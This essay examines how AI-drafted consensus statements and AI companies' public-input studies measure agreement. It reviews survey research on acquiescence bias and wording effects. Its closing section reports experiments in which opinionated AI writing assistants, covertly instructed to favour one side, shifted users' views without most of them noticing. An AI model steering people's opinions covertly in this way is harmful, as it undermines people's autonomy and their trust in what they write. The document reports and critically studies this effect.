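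Palomo Hernández also points to the choice of questions. A language model generated them from a small set of examples, and the researchers then removed any that were likely to elicit extremist views or offensive comments. This was a sensible way to protect participants, but it means the experiments measured approval on questions such as the voting age or a tax on sugary drinks, which are divisive but not the most contentious in politics. Agreement might well have been rarer on the removed questions, where someone is most likely to have a serious objection.

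In larger groups, a statement could also get a high approval rating after a minority's objection has been dropped in drafting. For 1,000 residents, Tessler and colleagues propose finding common ground at 100 tables of ten, combining the tables' statements in ten clusters of ten, and then combining the clusters' statements. People could inspect the statements at every level, which is a real benefit. But suppose a policy would seriously burden 5% of the residents. If the tables are random, about 60% of them will include nobody from that group (0.95¹⁰), and most of the others will include just one. That person's objection would have to be included in their table's statement, kept when that statement is combined with those from tables where nobody raised it, and kept again when the clusters are combined.

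*Beyond Moderation* describes an online discussion in which participants do talk to each other. Between rounds, an AI system drafts consensus statements for them to vote on, then proposes topics for the next round. Letting participants talk answers the complaint about isolation, but the proposed topics are meant to refine and extend areas of emerging consensus, so the search for agreement shapes what people discuss as well as what they rate.

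### Five statements instead of one

Another response is to produce several statements instead of one, as the process in *Generative Social Choice* does. The statements may contradict each other, so that people with different views can each find one that represents their views.

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tested it on abortion, where a single statement for everyone would be either very vague or very unpopular. They asked 100 US residents to write about their views at length, and a language model turned the answers into five statements. Three were clearly pro-choice and one was clearly pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but support for allowing it in cases of special hardship. A second sample of 100 people then rated these five statements and five others that the model had written from a single simple prompt.

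The raters weren't asked whether they agreed. The question was "how well does this summary capture your viewpoint on abortion?", and there were seven possible answers:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Very poorly | 0 |
| Poorly | 1 |
| Moderately | 2 |
| Well | 3 |
| Very well | 4 |
| Excellently | 5 |
| Exceptionally | 6 |

The scale is deliberately lopsided. Only two of the answers are clearly negative, and the midpoint is "well", so a person who chooses the midpoint has said something positive about the statement. Fish and colleagues put most of the answers on the favourable side so that people could distinguish between a statement they broadly agreed with and one that matched their views in detail. That suits their purpose, but it makes scores on this scale not comparable with scores on a balanced agreement scale.

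After collecting the ratings, the researchers assigned 20 people to each of the five statements so as to maximize the average rating. People rated their assigned statement 5.31 out of 6 on average. Eighty-four of the 100 felt it captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose an answer below "well".

The average rating across all ten statements was only 2.74, so each person's ratings add up to 27.4 on average. The researchers also assigned each person to one of the five comparison statements, which received an average rating of 5.15. Subtracting 5.31 and 5.15 for the two assigned statements leaves 16.94 for the other eight, or about 2.12 each, which is close to "moderately". People felt very well represented by their assigned statement in each set, but not particularly well by the rest.

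This is a good result for representation, which was Fish and colleagues' aim, but it isn't evidence of acceptance. A pro-life participant may say that the pro-life statement captures their view exceptionally well and still find the three pro-choice statements abhorrent. The five statements couldn't all become law together, so the 84 people can't be said to have approved any one policy.

The matching also explains much of the 5.31 rating. Most people will find a statement that fits among five different positions on abortion, and the researchers assigned people to statements after seeing their ratings. The comparison set, which came from one prompt, did nearly as well, with 78 people in the top two categories.

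The guarantee behind the process covers only groups above a certain size, while Scanlon's contractualist test has no minimum. Roughly, if a fifth of the people share a view, the slate will represent at least one of them. When the researchers looked for groups whose view the slate had missed, the largest they found had five members. All five would have given the top rating to a comparison statement that called for criminalizing abortion in every case, and none of them gave that rating to their assigned statement. A group needed 20 people to have a claim to its own statement, so by this standard nobody had been wronged. Fair representation needs such a threshold because a short slate can't have room for everyone. Under Scanlon's test, however, five people with a heavy enough burden can reasonably reject a principle, as the five in the outermost houses could on the island.

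### When nobody does the rating

A 2025 sequel by Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, introduced PROSE, a system that can build a slate of statements from almost any collection of texts. The researchers tried it on patients' reviews of birth control and obesity drugs, and on comments by residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, about how to improve their city. The user limits the slate's total length, to about 160 words in these tests, and PROSE divides that length among the statements.

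None of the patients or residents rated the statements. They had written their texts for other purposes, and it wasn't feasible to go back and ask them. A language model, GPT-4o, read what each person had written and predicted how they would rate each statement from 1 to 6. PROSE's average predicted ratings on the four datasets were between 3.39 and 3.87, better than those of all the simpler methods it was compared with.

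PROSE uses predicted ratings to choose its statements, so judging it by the same predictions would give it an unfair advantage. Boehmer and colleagues recognized this and used the model differently for the evaluation, having it reason step by step before giving a score. This avoids the circularity that made the best-of-four result hard to interpret.

The two sets of predictions were only weakly correlated, even though both were supposed to estimate the same people's opinions, so at least one of them isn't very accurate. The predictions may still be good enough to show that one method beats another on average, but they can't show that an actual patient would endorse a statement, let alone that the patient has no objection to it.

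Predictions can be fairly accurate when the model has more information about people's views. In the abortion study, where people had written at length and rated some example statements, the model's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. On an agreement scale, one point is the distance between "somewhat agree" and "neutral".

### What AI companies have asked the public

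AI companies have run their own exercises in public input, and most of them measure something other than agreement with a finished text.

In an early experiment in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements, and could vote on existing rules or add their own. The votes showed how popular each rule was individually. Tessler and colleagues note that on platforms like this, votes on separate statements can miss the reasons behind people's views.

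OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) took a less direct approach to measuring agreement with the Model Spec, a long document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries read examples of sensitive requests to a chatbot, each with four possible responses, and ranked the responses. A language model then ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and OpenAI announced that people "largely agree with the Spec".

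The participants had never been asked to read the Spec, though. They agreed with a model's interpretation of it, in examples that OpenAI had picked. If the 80% counts pairs of responses, ranking them at random would have given 50%. The disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, so an average over all topics understates the disagreement on these.

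OpenAI also used the rankings to look for improvements. In one version of the procedure, a model proposed changes to the Spec, tested them, and kept the ones that increased agreement with the participants. This again selects for approval, but among rules instead of statements. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't check the final proposals with the participants, and says that learning their actual views would require going back to ask them about each change and its effects. It adds that people judged each behaviour on its own, without weighing one principle against another. For example, someone might favour allowing erotica without having thought about children who use the same chatbot.

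The same participants had also rated criteria for a good response, and *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reported the results a few months later. Participants scored each criterion from −10 to 10. A positive score meant the model should follow the criterion, a negative score meant it should avoid doing so, and the size of the number showed how much the person cared. These scores are more informative than an approval rate because they distinguish a strong objection from a lack of enthusiasm.

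Averaging the scores can easily remove the advantage. Suppose 14 people rate the criterion "keep a neutral tone" at 7 and three rate it at −10, the strongest possible rejection. The average is 4, which looks like moderate support.

Hitzig and colleagues released the data in two forms. The full version keeps the conflicting criteria, about 15 for each request. The core version keeps at most four, chosen because they have high average ratings and are compatible with each other. One request came from a manager who thought women were too emotional for leadership and wanted to avoid hiring them without being sued. On average, participants wanted the model both to state a clear moral objection and to keep a neutral, non-judgmental tone. The core version includes neither criterion. Its criteria are that the model should warn about legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business case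 for women leaders, and not encourage job advertisements for men only. Probably few participants would object to any of these. But the core version omits the question that divided them, and anyone who read only that version wouldn't know it had come up.

Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant perspectives among the participants. They also tested both versions on new responses, with 982 people. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time, while the scores matched the whole crowd's average ranking about 75% of the time. An average is normally easier to predict than a person, but this means that criteria that fit the crowd quite well can be wrong about a given individual more than a third of the time.

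In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a much larger survey of nearly 52,000 Americans' hopes and fears about AI. For 48%, curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's was among their top three hopes, and 64% feared that AI would cause job losses. Such answers could help whoever drafts a principle see which burdens people worry about, but they don't show which principles those people would accept.

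In the most recent study, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026), people rated a process in which AI agents deliberated about AI policy on their behalf. In the main experiment, 746 people tried the process and rated how satisfied they were with it and how fair they thought it was. They preferred the agents to a simpler system in which they gave their input to a single AI model, but most would rather have taken part in person. The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the simpler system and taking part in person, and 82% of the gap in fairness. For example, if the simpler system had scored 4 for fairness and taking part in person had scored 5, the agents would have scored 4.82.

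The questions here incorporate the distinction Tessler and colleagues drew between accepting a process and agreeing with its outcome, so a person can rate the process as fair and dislike the resulting policy. The fairness ratings may also be too high. In separate tests, Prabhu found that an agent had more influence on the policy when it was instructed to be more verbose or less cooperative. Someone who politely asked their agent to listen to the others may therefore have had less influence, and could have rated the process as fair without knowing this.

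## Question-wording experiments on the tendency to agree

A known weakness of agreement scales is that some respondents agree with almost any assertion. More than a hundred studies have found this tendency, according to Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*. The survey researcher Jon Krosnick estimated this acquiescence bias at around 10%, a figure cited in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025). More recent experiments suggest that the bias varies too much with who answers and what they are asked for a single figure to describe it.

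### Why people agree

Saris and colleagues describe three explanations, each with some evidence behind it.

The simplest explanation for the tendency to agree is that it is a stable trait. Some people are polite and dislike friction, so they go along with what others put to them. If so, they will agree too readily with every draft, regardless of its author or length. Each approval rate would then be too high, though a comparison between two drafts could still be sound because the same people would inflate both ratings. A courteous draft might make this worse, since rejecting a text that acknowledges everybody's concerns probably feels ruder than rejecting a blunt one.

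Respondents may also agree out of deference. A statement in a questionnaire can look like something the researchers believe, and respondents who feel they have lower status may defer to it. If so, approval should rise when a university or a well-known company seems to endorse the draft, and fall when people think a program with no expertise wrote it. Consensus statements may also gain authority from the group, because the words "we believe" suggest that the others have already agreed. Researchers could test for deference by telling random halves of a sample different things about the author.

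People may also agree as a shortcut when they are tired, bored or unsure. People checking a claim tend to look for reasons it might be true before reasons it might be false, and those who want to finish may stop before looking for the second kind. If so, the bias should be strongest for long paragraphs, which take more effort to judge than a sentence and contain more to agree with. It should be weaker among people who know and care about the question. It may also be weaker in experiments like those with the Habermas Machine, where participants write down their own opinion before they rate anything.

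All three explanations could be true of different people, and they need different remedies. An attention check might catch someone taking a shortcut, but it would miss an attentive person who agrees out of politeness.

### The same claim in two directions

Hill and Roberts (2022), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, used opposite-keyed items to measure acquiescence on 53 questions in six surveys of about 8,000 people in the United States and China. For each question, they randomly assigned respondents to see either the original or its opposite. For example, some people read that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, and others that he had not. If nobody had a tendency to agree, the share who accepted the original claim would match the share who rejected its opposite.

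The original wording produced more apparent belief for 52 of the 53 questions. The gap was sometimes very large. For example, 64% accepted that the FBI director had told Congress about newly discovered emails relevant to the investigation of Hillary Clinton's server, but only 22% rejected the claim that he had kept this to himself. Paying people for accurate answers did not solve the problem.

Most of these questions concerned facts or rumours, but one stated a principle that a language model might easily draft. When Hill and Roberts asked whether presidential candidates should accept the outcome of an election even if they narrowly lose, 80% agreed. When they asked other people whether candidates "need not" accept a narrow defeat, only 52% disagreed. Depending on the wording, a newspaper could report that four in five Americans support the principle or that barely half do.

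Hill and Roberts propose a correction. Suppose that the tendency to agree adds a certain number of percentage points to support for the principle in the original wording, and takes the same number away in the opposite wording. Then:

support + bias = 80

support − bias = 52

Adding the two lines gives twice the support, 132, so support is 66%. Subtracting them gives twice the bias, 28, so the bias is 14 points. The mean of the two rates therefore estimates support, and half the gap between them estimates how much the original wording inflated it.

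The correction works only if the bias is equally strong in both directions. Hill and Roberts say they haven't tested this assumption, and they advise researchers to also report the two versions separately. True support would be 52% if the whole gap came from people agreeing too readily with the original, and 80% if it all came from people agreeing too readily with the opposite.

There are also reasons to be careful with this example. "Should" and "need not" aren't perfect opposites, since someone might think that a losing candidate ought to concede but has the right to go to court first. Hill and Roberts also asked the question in December 2020, just after Trump lost an election and refused to accept the result. In an interview for IGCC's *American Endorsement of Conspiracy Theories Is Smaller Than You Think*, Hill suspected that the gap might have been smaller at a calmer time.

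But bad negations don't seem to explain the general pattern. Hill and Roberts identified 35 questions whose opposite was a clean logical negation, usually made by adding or removing "not". The estimated bias averaged 8.9 points on these and 7.3 points on the other 18, so the cleaner questions showed slightly more bias, if anything.

### Who is in the gap

The corrected figure of 66% is an estimate for a population, and it is easy to misread as a count of people who hold a view. Suppose, to keep things simple, that everybody takes a side and that the gap consists entirely of people who would agree with either version. The 80% and the 52% then imply three groups:

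| Share of respondents | Original: "should accept" | Opposite: "need not accept" |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | Agree | Disagree |
| 28% | Agree | Agree |
| 20% | Disagree | Agree |

The correction in effect counts half of the 28% as supporters, though we have no particular reason to think that half of them are. Saris and colleagues make a similar complaint about questionnaires that mix positive and negative items to cancel out the tendency to agree. This puts people who agree with everything near the middle of the scale, although nothing shows that they belong there.

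The experiment also can't identify the people who agreed out of habit, because each respondent saw only one version. This matters more for the contractualist test than for an opinion poll, where a good average is enough to measure the level of support. To learn whether anybody has a reasonable objection, we need to find these people and ask them, since any one of them might bear a serious burden.

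Acquiescence also distorts dissent more than it distorts approval. In the election example, 20% did not agree under the original wording, while the corrected figure is 34%. The 14-point difference overstates support by about a fifth, but it leaves out about two-fifths of the people who don't support the principle. That is a large loss for anyone who uses dissent to find where the objections are.

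The method also needs large samples. If true support is about 66%, researchers need roughly 700 people for each version to get the margin of error on the gap down to five percentage points. They can't split a group of five people who have just rated their own consensus statement and correct its ratings this way, though they could pool many groups that discussed the same question.

### When the negative wording is the problem

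Opposite wordings can produce different results for reasons other than a tendency to agree. In the 1940s, the survey researcher Rugg asked one random half of a sample whether the country should forbid public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should allow them. Fifty-four per cent were willing to forbid the speeches, but 75% were unwilling to allow them. A tendency to agree would have produced the opposite pattern, with more support for a ban when the question was about forbidding. Hill and Roberts's formula would put support for a ban at 64.5% and the bias at minus 10.5 points.

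*Positive vs. Negative* (Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues, 2016) reviews this and later experiments and concludes that the pattern is fairly general. People tend to disagree with negative wordings more often than they agree with the positive equivalents. One explanation is that "forbid" sounds harsh, so people who would not allow something hesitate to forbid it.

Holleman and colleagues ran their own experiment on a website that helps Dutch voters compare their opinions with those of political parties. Before the 2014 local elections in Utrecht, they showed 31,112 users 16 policy statements, varying whether the wording was positive or negative. For example, one statement said either that the city should allow the most polluting cars into the centre or that it should ban them. The wording affected answers whether the negative was implied, as in "ban", or explicit, as in "not". The effects appeared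 mainly among users with less education and less interest in politics.

These policy statements are closer to AI-drafted principles than rumours about the Pope are, so the evidence deserves some weight. It suggests that the gap between two versions of a statement reflects at least two things, a tendency to agree (acquiescence) and a reluctance to endorse harsh or negative language, which can partly cancel out. Acquiescence may therefore be present even when the gap is small, and half of a large gap doesn't measure acquiescence alone.

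### How much depends on the panel

The best evidence about the size of the bias comes from a study by Hill and Roberts that contained a data error. In the December 2020 survey, the company that supplied the respondents had recorded the missing education level of 14 people as −3105. Hill and Roberts didn't notice, and these extreme values distorted their results on education. They had reported that less educated people showed more acquiescence, as earlier researchers had found. In a corrigendum, Hill and Roberts (2025) removed the 14 values and found the reverse. Their main results about acquiescence did not change.

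It was surprising that people with postgraduate degrees should be the most inclined to agree with anything. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, who had discovered the error, repeated the experiment in August 2025 to find out why. They used the original supplier, Lucid, which now belongs to a company called Cint, and a panel called Bovitz–Forthright that has a better record for the quality of its respondents. They kept the old statements from the 2016 American election campaign and added eight from 2024. Counting "not sure" as half an agreement, these were the average gaps between the two wordings, in percentage points:

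| Survey | Gap | Implied inflation in the original wording |
|---|---|---|
| Lucid, December 2020 | 14.7 | 7.4 |
| Lucid/Cint, August 2025 | 11.7 | 5.9 |
| Bovitz–Forthright, August 2025 | 4.9 | 2.5 |

On the better panel, the gap between the two wordings was less than half as large as on Lucid/Cint and was unrelated to education. One of the new statements was that the city manager of Springfield, Ohio, had confirmed credible reports of pets being eaten. For this statement, the gap was nearly 25 points among self-declared postgraduates on Lucid/Cint, but the better panel showed no significant gap at any level of education. Cruz and colleagues conclude that inattentive and dishonest respondents produced the strange result. Some people on Lucid/Cint probably claimed degrees they didn't have and then clicked through the questions.

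Researchers often add attention checks to deal with such respondents. Cruz and colleagues gave everyone a short passage about a local policy and three questions about its content. For people with the weaker panel's average level of education, their estimates imply a gap of about 17 points among those who got no questions right, 13 among those who got some right and 9 among those who got all three right. The checks helped, but even the people who passed showed a larger gap than the better panel as a whole, and a weak version of the odd link with education remained.

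Another result fits poorly with the idea that people agree because they are unsure. Cruz and colleagues offered a "not sure" option to a random half of respondents, which should have let uncertain people avoid agreeing or disagreeing. On the better panel, the wording effects were, if anything, strongest when that option was available.

A modest tendency to agree matters much more when the question is whether *anyone* objects than when it is how many people approve. If a draft got 80% approval, correcting for an inflation of 2.5 points would lower true support only to 77.5%, which would change few people's view of the draft. If it got 95%, the same correction would raise the share who don't endorse it from 5% to 7.5%, so the rating would have hidden a third of them. The inflation may well be smaller near the top of the scale, where there are fewer people left to sway. Cruz and colleagues also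 obtained their figure from 20 true-or-false claims about election campaigns, so it can't be assumed to hold for a consensus statement.

By removing inconsistent raters, Bakker and colleagues probably made their sample more like the better panel.

### Comparisons between groups

Comparing approval between groups avoids the problem of acquiescence only if the groups are equally prone to it. Hill and Roberts found more acquiescence at both political extremes than among moderates, and more for claims that suited the respondent's own side. For the most widely reported fake news stories, the link between people's politics and what they believed was 45% weaker in the opposite-keyed version. A researcher who compared how liberals and conservatives rated an AI-drafted statement could therefore mistake a difference in the habit of agreeing for a difference of opinion.

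*Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) examines how the tendency to agree affects criterion validity, the degree to which a measure is related to other things it ought to be related to. Across 160 tests on attitudes such as populism and sexism, acquiescence could severely distort the strength of the relationships between attitudes, and sometimes made a negative relationship look positive. The size of the bias varied across samples and attitudes. Two common remedies, balanced sets of items and statistical models of the bias, led to different estimates.

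The tendency to agree could easily distort a study of AI drafts. Suppose researchers ask people how far they agree with a consensus statement and with the claim that "AI systems can be trusted to be fair". People who agree with everything will score high on both. The researchers might then report that trust in AI leads people to accept AI-drafted statements, when part of the link between the two scores comes from the tendency to agree.

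### Asking without the word "agree"

Many survey methodologists would rather drop the agreement scale than correct it. An item-specific question, also called a construct-specific question, has answer options that describe what is being measured. For example, a researcher asks people to rate their health from excellent to bad, instead of asking how far they agree that their health is excellent.

Saris and colleagues explain why the item-specific version should be easier to answer. To answer the agreement version, people have to understand the sentence, work out that it is about how good their health is, judge how good it is, and then translate that judgment into a degree of agreement. The item-specific version removes the translation step. It also avoids an ambiguity in "disagree". Someone may disagree with "I am generally a happy person" because they are unhappy, or because they are *always*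 happy and "generally" is too weak.

Policy statements have the same ambiguity. If a draft calls for housing subsidies only for people with jobs, one person may disagree because they want no subsidies and another because they want subsidies for everybody. Both would give the same answer on an agreement scale. An item-specific question could be "Who should get help with housing costs?", with answers ranging from "nobody" to "everybody".

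Saris and colleagues compared the two formats in four experiments in the European Social Survey, a large academic survey that interviews random samples of the population. They asked the same people about the same topics in more than one format and used the correlations between answers to estimate each question's quality, meaning the share of the variation in answers that comes from the opinion the question is meant to measure. The rest comes from random error or from people's habits in answering a particular kind of question.

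In one experiment, people in 23 countries answered questions about how many immigrants of different kinds their country should admit. The item-specific question had four answers, from "allow many" to "allow none". Its quality was between 0.76 and 0.89, depending on the group of immigrants and on when in the interview people answered. A five-point agreement scale scored between 0.48 and 0.51, and a seven-point one between 0.44 and 0.47. The agreement version asked whether the country should allow "more" people, which isn't quite the same question. But agreement scales mostly had lower quality in the other experiments too, including one on the effects of immigration in which a seven-point scale scored only 0.27 to 0.35.

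These figures look worrying for consensus experiments, which often use seven-point scales. However, Saris and colleagues labelled only the ends of their seven-point scales, while Bakker and colleagues labelled every point, which may make the scale easier to use. Saris and colleagues also can't say how much of the lost quality was due to acquiescence. Some may have come from people interpreting the scale differently, for instance by using "strongly" to mean they were sure of their answer.

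When Saris and colleagues asked whether doctors keep the whole truth from patients, quality was poor in every format, and in many countries one of the agreement versions did better than the item-specific one. They think people just didn't know what doctors do, a problem that better wording can't fix.

Other researchers have found less difference between the formats. Lelkes and Weiss (2015), in *Much ado about acquiescence*, used two waves of the 2012 American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, to compare the two formats on questions about whether people feel they can influence politics. The item-specific questions were no more reliable or valid than the agreement questions, even among the people most likely to acquiesce. Lelkes and Weiss conclude that either agreement questions do little harm or item-specific questions don't fix the problem.

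*Investigating acquiescence response bias in a few Swedish questions* (Wessman, 2023) tested ten political proposals on 4,444 members of a Swedish online panel. Wessman asked some of them about two of the proposals in both directions, for example whether to make the public sector smaller and whether to make it larger. Fewer than 1% gave the most favourable answer to both versions of either proposal. This is some of the most direct evidence against widespread acquiescence, because the same people answered both versions.

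Wessman's test would catch only extreme cases. A person who partially agreed with making the public sector smaller and partially agreed with making it larger would not count as contradictory, and we would expect someone who is being polite to agree mildly. Four of the five answers on the Swedish agreement scale also expressed some degree of agreement. Answers to the item-specific questions predicted related facts about people slightly better, but those questions appeared one to a page while the others appeared in a grid, so the layout may have caused the difference.

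Interviews help explain why the results are so mixed. Dykema, Garbarski and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Trust in Medical Researchers*, gave 64 people one of the two formats and then asked them about their answers. Neither format was more valid, but the agreement scale was more consistent from question to question. Dykema and colleagues warn that acquiescence may have caused some of this consistency, since people who always agree give consistent answers.

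People who lacked knowledge answered differently in the two formats. On the agreement scale they could choose "neither agree nor disagree", and one participant did so while explaining that he knew nothing about the subject. The item-specific questions had no middle option. Asked how often researchers treat people from their ethnic group like guinea pigs, another participant answered "never", then said this was because they didn't know. An analyst would have recorded a firm and favourable opinion. Researchers who replace an agreement scale should therefore add a clear "don't know" option, because the new questions may otherwise also produce false approval.

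Saris and colleagues' experiments are by far the largest, and they give good reason to use item-specific questions when a statement concerns a single quantity, such as the level of a tax. They don't show that such questions would lower approval rates, because a question can be noisy without being biased toward "yes".

### Statements that make several claims

Most of the sentences in these experiments make one claim, and many are about facts that respondents couldn't easily check. In Hill and Roberts's surveys, acquiescence was larger in China than in the United States, perhaps because the Chinese respondents had to judge unfamiliar rumours about American politics. People who rate a statement about the voting age know what the question is about, so they may acquiesce less. But the length and friendliness of AI drafts could make them acquiesce more. We can't tell from these experiments which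 effect is stronger.

A deeper difficulty is that a consensus statement usually makes several claims, so it has no clean opposite. Some of Hill and Roberts's items have this problem. One says that the financier George Soros is behind a plot to destabilize the American government, take control of the media and put the world under his control. Their reversed version says that he is not trying to do any of these things. Someone who believes only the part about the media should reject both versions.

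Suppose that an AI draft on housing makes three claims, that 80% of people accept each one, and that their opinions on the three are independent. If people agree only with statements they accept in full, 51.2% will agree with the draft (0.8³). Only the 0.8% who reject all three claims (0.2³) will agree with a reversed draft that denies all three, so 99.2% will disagree with it. The correction formula would put support for the original draft at 75.2% instead of the true 51.2%, and the bias at minus 24 points, even though nobody in this example has any tendency to acquiesce.

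The logical opposite would be "at least one of these three claims is wrong". That wording would make the arithmetic work, but it is a strange thing to ask people, and their agreement wouldn't show which claim they rejected.

A workable substitute is to split the draft into separate claims and ask about each with an opposite-keyed or item-specific question. This shows which claims people disagree with, but not whether they accept the whole draft, because someone may tolerate one claim only when it comes with another. Bell and colleagues found that ratings of single principles can miss a clear preference between whole constitutions.

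Researchers could also have the same model draft a rival statement for an incompatible policy, which avoids the need for a clean negation of the original. The rival would have the same length and tone and go through the same selection for approval, so that it read equally well. Random halves of a sample would then rate one draft each. Suppose 85% endorse the original and 60% endorse the rival. Since the halves are alike, at least 45% of people would endorse whichever draft they were shown (85 + 60 − 100), even though the two policies can't both be adopted.

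Some of the 45% may be able to live with either policy, which comes close to non-rejection, while others would agree with anything that sounded reasonable. A third draft, written in the same pleasant style but for a policy with obvious and serious drawbacks, would help to tell them apart. If many people endorsed that one too, it would be hard to trust the 85% figure.

A forced choice shows each person both drafts and asks which they prefer. Cruz and colleagues recommend such questions, and the American National Election Study now uses them for disputed facts. It shows people a claim and its opposite, asks which is more likely to be true, and then asks how confident they are. The order of the options needs to vary at random. Hill and Roberts found that among people who thought Russia had tried to interfere in the 2016 election, 32% chose "extremely" confident when that option came first and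 24% when it came last.

The result of a forced choice also depends on the alternatives offered. Hill and Roberts turned a true-or-false question about whether Barack Obama's health care law had created "death panels" into a choice between three descriptions of the law. About a fifth of the people who had accepted the death panel rumour now chose a different false description, that the law had nationalized health care. Similarly, an AI draft could easily beat a weak alternative but lose to a good one.

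Some studies of AI-drafted statements already contain parts of these designs. Bell and colleagues asked people to choose between two constitutions, and participants in the Habermas Machine experiments chose between a first draft and its revision. Those comparisons were meant to find the better text, and the competing texts weren't opposites. The abortion study by Fish and colleagues is closer to these designs, because every rater saw both pro-choice and pro-life statements. Fish and colleagues asked how well each statement captured the rater's view, a question that is harder to answer favorably out of politeness than a request for agreement. But anyone with the individual ratings could count how many people said that two contradictory statements both captured their view well.

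## Experiments on being shown a draft

Researchers who reverse the wording of a question assume that people already have an opinion and that the agreement scale distorts it. Reading a draft may also change the opinion itself. Someone who would have proposed one rule for sharing out hospital appointments may read a draft of a different rule and come to favour it, or at least stop thinking about their own. Whether their high rating is still good evidence that they would not reject the statement depends on how the draft had this effect.

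### Anchors, defaults and reasons

In an experiment published in 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a numbered wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among people who saw 65. This effect is called anchoring, and it occurred even though the number on the wheel carried no information about the United Nations.

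Unlike a number, a paragraph of opinion contains reasons, so people who move toward it may be responding to a good argument. There is also no single scale on which to measure the movement. *Anchored Sequential Deliberation* (2026), a mathematical study of group decisions, places people on a line and assumes that each argues for a point between their own ideal and the current proposal. For example, someone who wants a tax of 20 pence on sugary drinks, and is pulled a quarter of the way toward a proposal of 40 pence, will argue for 25. The paper notes that when positions don't fall on a line, there may be more than one point in between. Someone who wants housing subsidies for everybody could move toward a draft that limits them to people in work by accepting a lower rate for the unemployed, or by accepting a time limit.

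In this model, anchoring slows the group down but never makes its long-run decision worse, as measured by social cost. That is a fair defence of anchoring as a way to reach decisions, but it doesn't help us interpret the approval ratings, because people in the model no longer argue for what they would have wanted without the proposal. The social cost to the group can also be low even when one person bears a heavy burden.

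A draft can also benefit from a default effect, the tendency to go along with whatever will happen unless somebody objects. A draft shown alone looks like the default. People who would have been content with any of several rules will accept it, and people who would have preferred a different rule may not bother to say so.

The third effect is persuasion. The draft gives reasons, and people change their minds because of them.

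Someone persuaded by a good argument really does agree, so persuasion doesn't count against reading a rating as agreement, although an argument that leaves out the main cost of a policy can produce sincere agreement too. Anchoring does count against reading a rating this way, because the same person would have answered differently after reading a different text, for no reason they would accept as a good one. Default effects are harder to classify. They make "agree" a poor sign that a person favours the draft, but someone who lets a proposal stand has at least not noticed anything intolerable in it, which is some evidence that they would not reject it.

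### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Most of the experimental evidence concerns AI that helps people write. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

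In a survey after the task, 35% of the people who had written without an assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had the favourable assistant. The critical assistant moved opinions about as far in the other direction. The effects were small, around a fifth of a standard deviation, but the task took only about six minutes.

Argument alone probably doesn't explain these shifts. If the assistant had gradually convinced people, their posts should have moved toward its position as they wrote, but the posts leaned that way from the first sentence. Most people were also unaware of the slant. Only 10% of those whose assistant shared their view, and 30% of those whose assistant opposed it, said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly have inferred their opinions from what they had just written.

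Sterling Williams-Ceci and several of the same researchers followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. The first compared three groups who wrote about standardized testing in education: one wrote unaided, one wrote with an AI assistant that favoured the tests, and one read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, people with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote unaided. The list had a weaker effect even though it contained the same arguments, so the difference must come from something about writing with the assistant.

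Someone who rates a finished AI draft is in much the same position as someone who reads a list, so we should expect a shift of less than half a point from reading alone. People who edit or critique a draft before rating it, as in the Habermas Machine experiments, come closer to co-writing.

About 30% of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its words, and they moved toward its position too. They had chosen to refuse the suggestions, so they weren't a random group, but people who refuse are likely to be those who disagree, which would make their shift look smaller than it was.

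In the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who had the assistant moved toward its side, while those of people who wrote unaided did not change. The researchers warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others afterwards, but "nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. Roughly three-quarters of the people who had the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

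Labeling a consensus statement as AI-written and possibly one-sided probably won't do much, because readers still have to work out what, if anything, is missing.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had written with an opinionated assistant, asking them to explain their choices while watching a replay. One participant called the suggestions "more like a default". Another accepted some because they "didn't contradict what I was going to say". A third had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but took up one criticism after another because they "weren't wrong". Participants felt in control throughout, since they could always delete the text later. Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment and found that seeing suggestions about a topic strongly predicted writing about it, even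 in sentences that people composed themselves.

The participant who had planned to write about benefits shows why such acceptance is hard to interpret. Each criticism was true, as far as this person could tell, and agreeing with it was reasonable, but the assistant had changed the selection of points. A consensus statement can be selective in the same way if it lists four true considerations and leaves out a fifth. A rater who checks each sentence for errors will find none.

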